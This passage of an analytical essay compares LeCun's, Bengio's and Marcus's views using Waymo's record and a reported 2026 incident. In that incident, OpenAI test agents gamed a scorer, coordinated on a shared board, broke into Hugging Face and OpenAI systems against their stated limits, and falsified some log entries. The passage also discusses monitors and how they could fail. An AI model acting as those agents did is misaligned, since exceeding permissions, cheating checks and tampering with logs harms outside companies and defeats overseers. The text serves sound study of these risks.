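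Machines still need far more practice than people do. Waymo (2026) puts its cars' experience at more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, yet they still misread closed lanes that most learners would understand. The cars drove most of those miles carrying passengers, after they were already good enough to drive alone, so the figure overstates how much practice they needed. But the gap with LeCun's 20 hours is too wide for this to matter much.

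The robotaxis also still run on systems built for driving, so their progress has not shown that general-purpose models can drive.

All four claims therefore survive in some form. But a machine can now be trusted to take a passenger across a busy city, and on present evidence the passenger is safer than with an average human driver. "AI cannot drive" is therefore wrong in the simpler sense that most listeners probably give it.

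The rebuttal's premise now holds mainly for how widely driverless cars can operate and how they handle unusual situations. These limits support LeCun's version of the argument, which was always about coping with the unfamiliar, much more than the version that simply pointed to the absence of robotaxis. But Waymo's results in Atlanta are some evidence against even LeCun's version. The city has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, yet Waymo's cars had 86% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over the first 5.4 million miles, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). A system that had merely memorised Phoenix could not have done that. The cars rely on detailed maps, which make a new city less unfamiliar to them than it would be to a visitor, but the maps don't show how other drivers will behave.

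### Brooks's forecast and Etzioni's canary

Brooks has been right about Tesla and about the promises for 2020, but he was too pessimistic about Waymo. In January 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's service in San Francisco or Phoenix is very close to what he described, at least six years early. His date was too late even allowing for two fair objections he could raise: the stops are not entirely arbitrary, since at Las Vegas airport, for instance, the cars stop only in dedicated zones, and people still help the cars remotely.

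His argument about AGI is unaffected, because its lower bound was a machine that drives at least as well as a person anywhere a person can, and no such machine exists.

Waymo clearly has a limited car that reduces accidents, but Etzioni's canary is human-level driving, which is a higher standard. Waymo's cars also have 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure doesn't count crashes with wheelchair users, Etzioni's example of a hard case, separately, but it suggests that the cars deal well with people in the road.

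Driverless cars have not yet met Etzioni's criterion of human-level driving, so his canary is still alive. A car that enters closed lanes and loses track of a police officer hidden behind a van does not drive at a human level. Someone who measured that level by injuries per mile in city traffic could reasonably say that the cars reached it some time ago. Etzioni did not say which measure he meant, and in 2020 he had little reason to, since it was natural to assume that machines would match people in safety and adaptability at about the same time. Waymo's cars became safer first, and nobody knows how long they will take to become as adaptable as people.

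## 2026: AI agents exceed their permissions, and the two sides explain why

California took Waymo's cars off its freeways in November 2026 because they kept crossing limits they had failed to recognise. Four months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. No person had told them to, and they had correctly described in writing the limits they crossed. Until then, people who feared loss of control had relied mostly on arguments and laboratory experiments, but now both sides had a real case to explain.

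### The July break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gave an agent a program with a specified flaw and instructions to use only that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its products because it wanted to see what the models could do without them.

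OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which the company's models had never solved. Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the test designers' estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what the agents had done.

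On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a shared server, where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The hard tasks caused this traffic, since 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

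The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had found the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its flag, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer. ("Inferred" and similar words here describe what the agents wrote while working, known as their chain of thought, and do not imply experiences.) On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents in all took part in an attack on the company, hoping to find records of earlier test runs.

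Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and much less at stealing answers. It was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so most of the agents already had what they needed to pass.

The agents' motive is less certain than the numbers. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind the other 95%. But the agents repeatedly state an interest in the scorer in messages that the investigators read themselves, and in its own review OpenAI agrees with them about the motive.

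People stopped the agents in several stages. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, according to METR (2026). By then the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer. Dubach reports that Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. On 16 July the company announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, though it still did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Meanwhile, other agents had turned to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a cluster of research computers. An OpenAI alarm finally went off on 19 July, and staff began shutting down the tests. OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face a day later.

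OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the alarm. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the team had seen. They rebuilt the shared server after the agents' heavy use crashed it, unknowingly erasing an earlier message board. The agents had a new board and a new route to the internet on the day the rebuild finished. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

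The following week, Anthropic announced that its agents had left test environments on three occasions and gained access to three companies, according to interruptrr's newsletter *When AI escapes*. The newsletter also mentions similar incidents at Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Carelessness at OpenAI alone therefore can't explain the incidents, although several companies may have been careless in the same way.

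### LeCun: leaky sandboxes

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed, and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He considers such incidents "totally preventable".

The claim that the agents did as they were asked is wrong if it refers to their instructions, which permitted them to exploit only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

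LeCun has a better case if "asked" covers what the training rewarded. While OpenAI was training the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them to get higher scores, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the break-in. If so, it had unintentionally trained its agents to do what its instructions later forbade. But this is what people on Bengio's side mean by misalignment, as in the experiment with the coin in the video game, so LeCun's description and Bengio's would differ mostly in tone.

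His criticism of the engineering is much stronger. OpenAI admits that its monitors, which read agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the rate at which a model broke into surrounding systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

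Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, goes further in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argues that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of "rogue" models suits OpenAI because it shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful. She has a point about the word "rogue", which makes a management failure sound like something nobody could control. But OpenAI's full account seems less self-serving, since it describes ignored warnings, missing monitors and a training process that rewarded cheating.

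Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to restrict and monitor AI without much prompting, because customers will not buy systems that make too many errors. OpenAI did protect its customers' version, but it gave much weaker protection to its internal tests, which no customer would see. The argument therefore seems right about products, but commercial pressure was largely missing from the internal tests, where the trouble began.

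In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun shifted his argument to AI's capabilities. According to 박, he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software development it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. The agents in July surely could not have come close to controlling humanity. But the exception for software matters here, because breaking into computers is a software skill. The agents found and combined several flaws that nobody had known about, so they did more than reproduce existing knowledge.

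On the same visit he brought up the teenage driver again. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) gives the learning time as "a few hours of practice" instead of 20 hours. He takes the lack of Level 5 cars as a sign of a huge gap between systems that understand language and systems that understand the real world, but the break-in didn't require understanding the real world.

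LeCun also told the audience in Seoul that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and take over. The July break-in could easily be one of the small early failures he expects people to learn from. But people can learn only if they respond, and although a team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, no one stopped the agents until July.

### Bengio: the behaviour he expected

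Bengio told AFP in September that people like him had long expected this. He regards unauthorised action by autonomous systems as the central threat, and spoke of agents that could get through security barriers and "enter any company" (The Straits Times). He still sounded alarmed in late November, judging by the headline of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

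He has also written a short note on why language models misbehave, which the American political news site Talking Points Memo summarises. Models absorb goals and habits from human writing that their developers never chose. Training then rewards behaviour that the developers did not notice. A concrete goal such as capturing a flag usually overrides a vague one such as not cheating, because it is always clear whether the flag has been captured, while what counts as cheating is open to interpretation. In the note he also applies his earlier argument from instrumental convergence to self-preservation.

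The July records fit some of this very well. The agents pursued the flag and the score very persistently, and OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. The collecting is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

Self-preservation fits much less well. The agents often had to find out whether a trick would work by trying it, at the risk of ruining the attempt at their own task. A number of them did so, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. An agent with a strong tendency to protect itself would hardly have volunteered. (One could answer that the group's goal had replaced the agent's own, but then the theory has to explain where that loyalty came from. OpenAI's guess is that it came from training the models to work in teams.)

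Vagueness is also only part of the explanation. The rule about the specified flaw was clear, and agents restated it correctly, but they still found ways round it. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

This is also evidence on Mitchell's 2021 argument that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous might well have too much common sense to do monstrous things. The agents understood fairly well what people would object to, but in most cases this did not stop them. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the board when the attack took off soon joined it. Some refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Understanding a limit therefore had some effect on what agents did, but not a reliable one.

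The evidence on concealment is the most mixed. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed an interest in altering the logs of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries, in small and obvious trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tried to deceive the automated scorer and showed no interest in deceiving people. They also did not alter their chains of thought, so anyone who looked could read their plans to cheat. Bengio worries about systems that hide their failures from the people in charge. These agents were developing some of the methods such systems would need, but they were not using them to hide failures from people.

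Like LeCun, Bengio has an alternative to promote. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI, and on 16 September Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Talking Points Memo, he believes that a basic change in how developers train models could more or less eliminate the dangers without stopping development. He and LeCun agree on more than their interviews suggest, since both think that companies are building AI on the wrong foundation and that a better one would be safe.

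### A skeptic who is alarmed

Someone can doubt the technology and still fear it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has for years criticised the claims made for language models, wrote *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* soon after OpenAI first admitted its part in the break-in. He complained that the company had stacked the deck by disabling its safeguards, and that its statement read like marketing. He also took some comfort that the system "was just trying to cheat on a test" and had not invented a goal of its own.

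He nevertheless called the incident a wake-up call. He argued that every safeguard built so far has had flaws, so further incidents are likely, and that nobody knows how serious they could become. He wants companies to slow down, or to pause until their safety work has caught up.

Marcus wrote a month before the detailed reports, which slightly weaken his reassurance. The agents did not invent a final goal, but they adopted goals from one another and organised work that none of their developers had assigned. His conclusion does not depend on that detail, because it rests on the systems' unreliability. A system that lacks judgement and has access to powerful tools can do a lot of damage, so doubts about its intelligence are a reason not to let it run unsupervised. LeCun could accept nearly everything Marcus writes about the limits of language models and would still have to answer this argument.

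Other outside experts disagreed about how significant the incident was. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had done the same for years. But the models had become more capable, and he expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point for AI safety. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability. A failed attempt to cheat on a test falls well short of establishing that, though the case does show that agents can organise at scale without permission.

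### What each explanation predicts

Neither side disputes that the agents exceeded their permissions or that people regained control. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, the incident was not a loss of control, because regaining it was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' parameters, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. This is one reason staff could end the runs once they had noticed the agents. Ending the runs would not have stopped an agent that had copied itself to machines elsewhere.

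LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether better engineering is enough and whether more capable systems would be harder to stop. The break-in does little to settle either question, because both of them would expect clever agents to get out of a poorly secured sandbox, but other observations would distinguish their views.

| Observation | If better engineering is enough | If more capable systems are harder to stop |
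|---|---|---|
| Break-outs from well-built test environments | Rare, even with stronger models | More common with each stronger model |
| Agents rewarded for stopping at impossible tasks | Cheat less | Cheat less where monitors can see them |
| Chains of thought once developers monitor them | Still reveal what agents are doing | Reveal less and less |
| Time needed to regain control | Falls as monitoring improves | Rises as agents get better at hiding |

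Some evidence from 2026 already bears on this table. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured is the best support for LeCun, since it came from ordinary precautions that the company already had. However, it concerns one model and one test, and a company can cancel much of the benefit by running more agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in 20 would break into other systems without the precautions and one in 2,000 with them. A company that launched 20,000 agents would then have ten offenders instead of 1,000. That is far better, but ten could still cause trouble, since a single agent started the message board in July.

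Saxe's remark supports the other side. If companies had run such tests for years without a disaster of this kind, and the tests had stayed much the same, then the stronger models are the most likely reason for the change. The rebuilt server is weaker evidence for the same side. The agents got round the repair within a day, but the people who repaired the server did not know about the message board, so they were not trying to prevent one.

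OpenAI's claim about its monitors could support either side. It describes the system as it was in August, after researchers had studied the break-in and improved their ability to detect that kind of behaviour, so the system would do well on the case it had learned from. It also relies on reading what agents write to themselves, and in July the agents were completely candid. If future models remain so while developers watch and penalise them, LeCun's confidence in engineering will look justified, but if they learn to leave out the incriminating parts, the best tool available will stop working when people need it most.

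OpenAI has in effect begun a trial of this. It now requires monitoring for all tests and training in which its stronger models use tools, and its staff are supposed to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also rewarding agents for reporting that a task is broken. People would learn more from a year or two of honest reports on break-outs, including the number of agents and the strength of the models, than from another exchange of interviews between LeCun and Bengio. A year without reported break-outs would not settle the dispute, because some might have gone undetected.

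### Traffic cones and sandboxes

In both the break-in and the freeway case, a system that performs very well in most conditions went where it was not allowed to go, and a first repair failed. LeCun treats the lack of a Level 5 car as a sign of a fundamental problem, but the break-in as an ordinary engineering failure. Someone who shares Bengio's fears may do the opposite, dismissing the cars' trouble with cones as a fault that engineers will soon fix and treating the break-in as a sign of what is to come.

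Neither side can treat a case as typical just because it suits its argument. If poor human design explains the break-in, it could also explain why cars misread roadworks, and then the ban is weak evidence of what AI fundamentally lacks. If a failed repair shows that a problem is fundamental, that applies to Waymo as well as to OpenAI.

One difference does justify treating them differently. The cars apparently did not recognise that the lanes were closed, whereas the agents recognised the limit and crossed it. Greater ability should help with the first kind of failure. It would not obviously help with the second, and could make it worse, since an agent with the same tendencies and more skill would get further. However, a better-informed agent would have discovered that the scorer was not checking, so it would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, though it would still have cheated.

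Waymo needs permission from California's regulators to return to the freeways, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when its agents were safe enough to resume work.

### The calls to slow down

By the time OpenAI published its account in August, it had paused part of the training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown across the whole industry, though not a halt. The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026) quotes his argument that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

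In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed agreement. Oh explains that agreement may not be enough. Every company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but each fears that a competitor will promise to slow down and then build a much stronger model. Countries face the same problem. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins". After Amodei described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering.

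Bengio wants treaties like those for nuclear weapons. Oh sees a weakness in the comparison, because inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant much more easily than a data centre, and because private companies develop most AI. The extra year in Amodei's proposal would help only if researchers can make progress on controlling powerful systems before those systems exist. The break-in suggests that they can do some of this work beforehand, since most of the precautions OpenAI lacked in July required no new science.

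LeCun thinks the warnings are themselves harmful. He told Forlini that it is "incredibly destructive" for company heads to tell people that AI could kill them all, because it terrifies the public. He also suspects their motives. On 22 November he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models (also called open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run) and "he would stay in control" (NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026)). He compared this with the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing, though NDTV adds that their history is more complicated than he suggests.

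He had made the charge before, when Anthropic reported that attackers had used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with little human help. He accused the company of scaring people with doubtful studies to get rules that would shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

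Rules can favour large companies. If safety audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a laboratory with $40 million would spend half. A general slowdown would also tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Lawmakers and regulators should take these effects seriously even if they think Amodei is entirely sincere.

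The charge is less convincing as an account of Amodei's aims. He said in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he has called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His stated objection is that a developer who releases a dangerous model cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, which is true regardless of who benefits from the argument. LeCun, who has a commercial interest of his own, also calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the industry. A company might accept bad publicity in return for favourable rules, but that would be a strange choice for one whose revenue depends on people trusting its product.

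The warnings could be true whatever the motives behind them. Bengio runs a non-profit, and Marcus has no frontier model to protect. Marcus is at least as suspicious of the companies' publicity as LeCun is, and he wants to make them clearly liable for the harm their systems do. Liability would cost companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic little if LeCun is right that such incidents are totally preventable, but a great deal if he is wrong.
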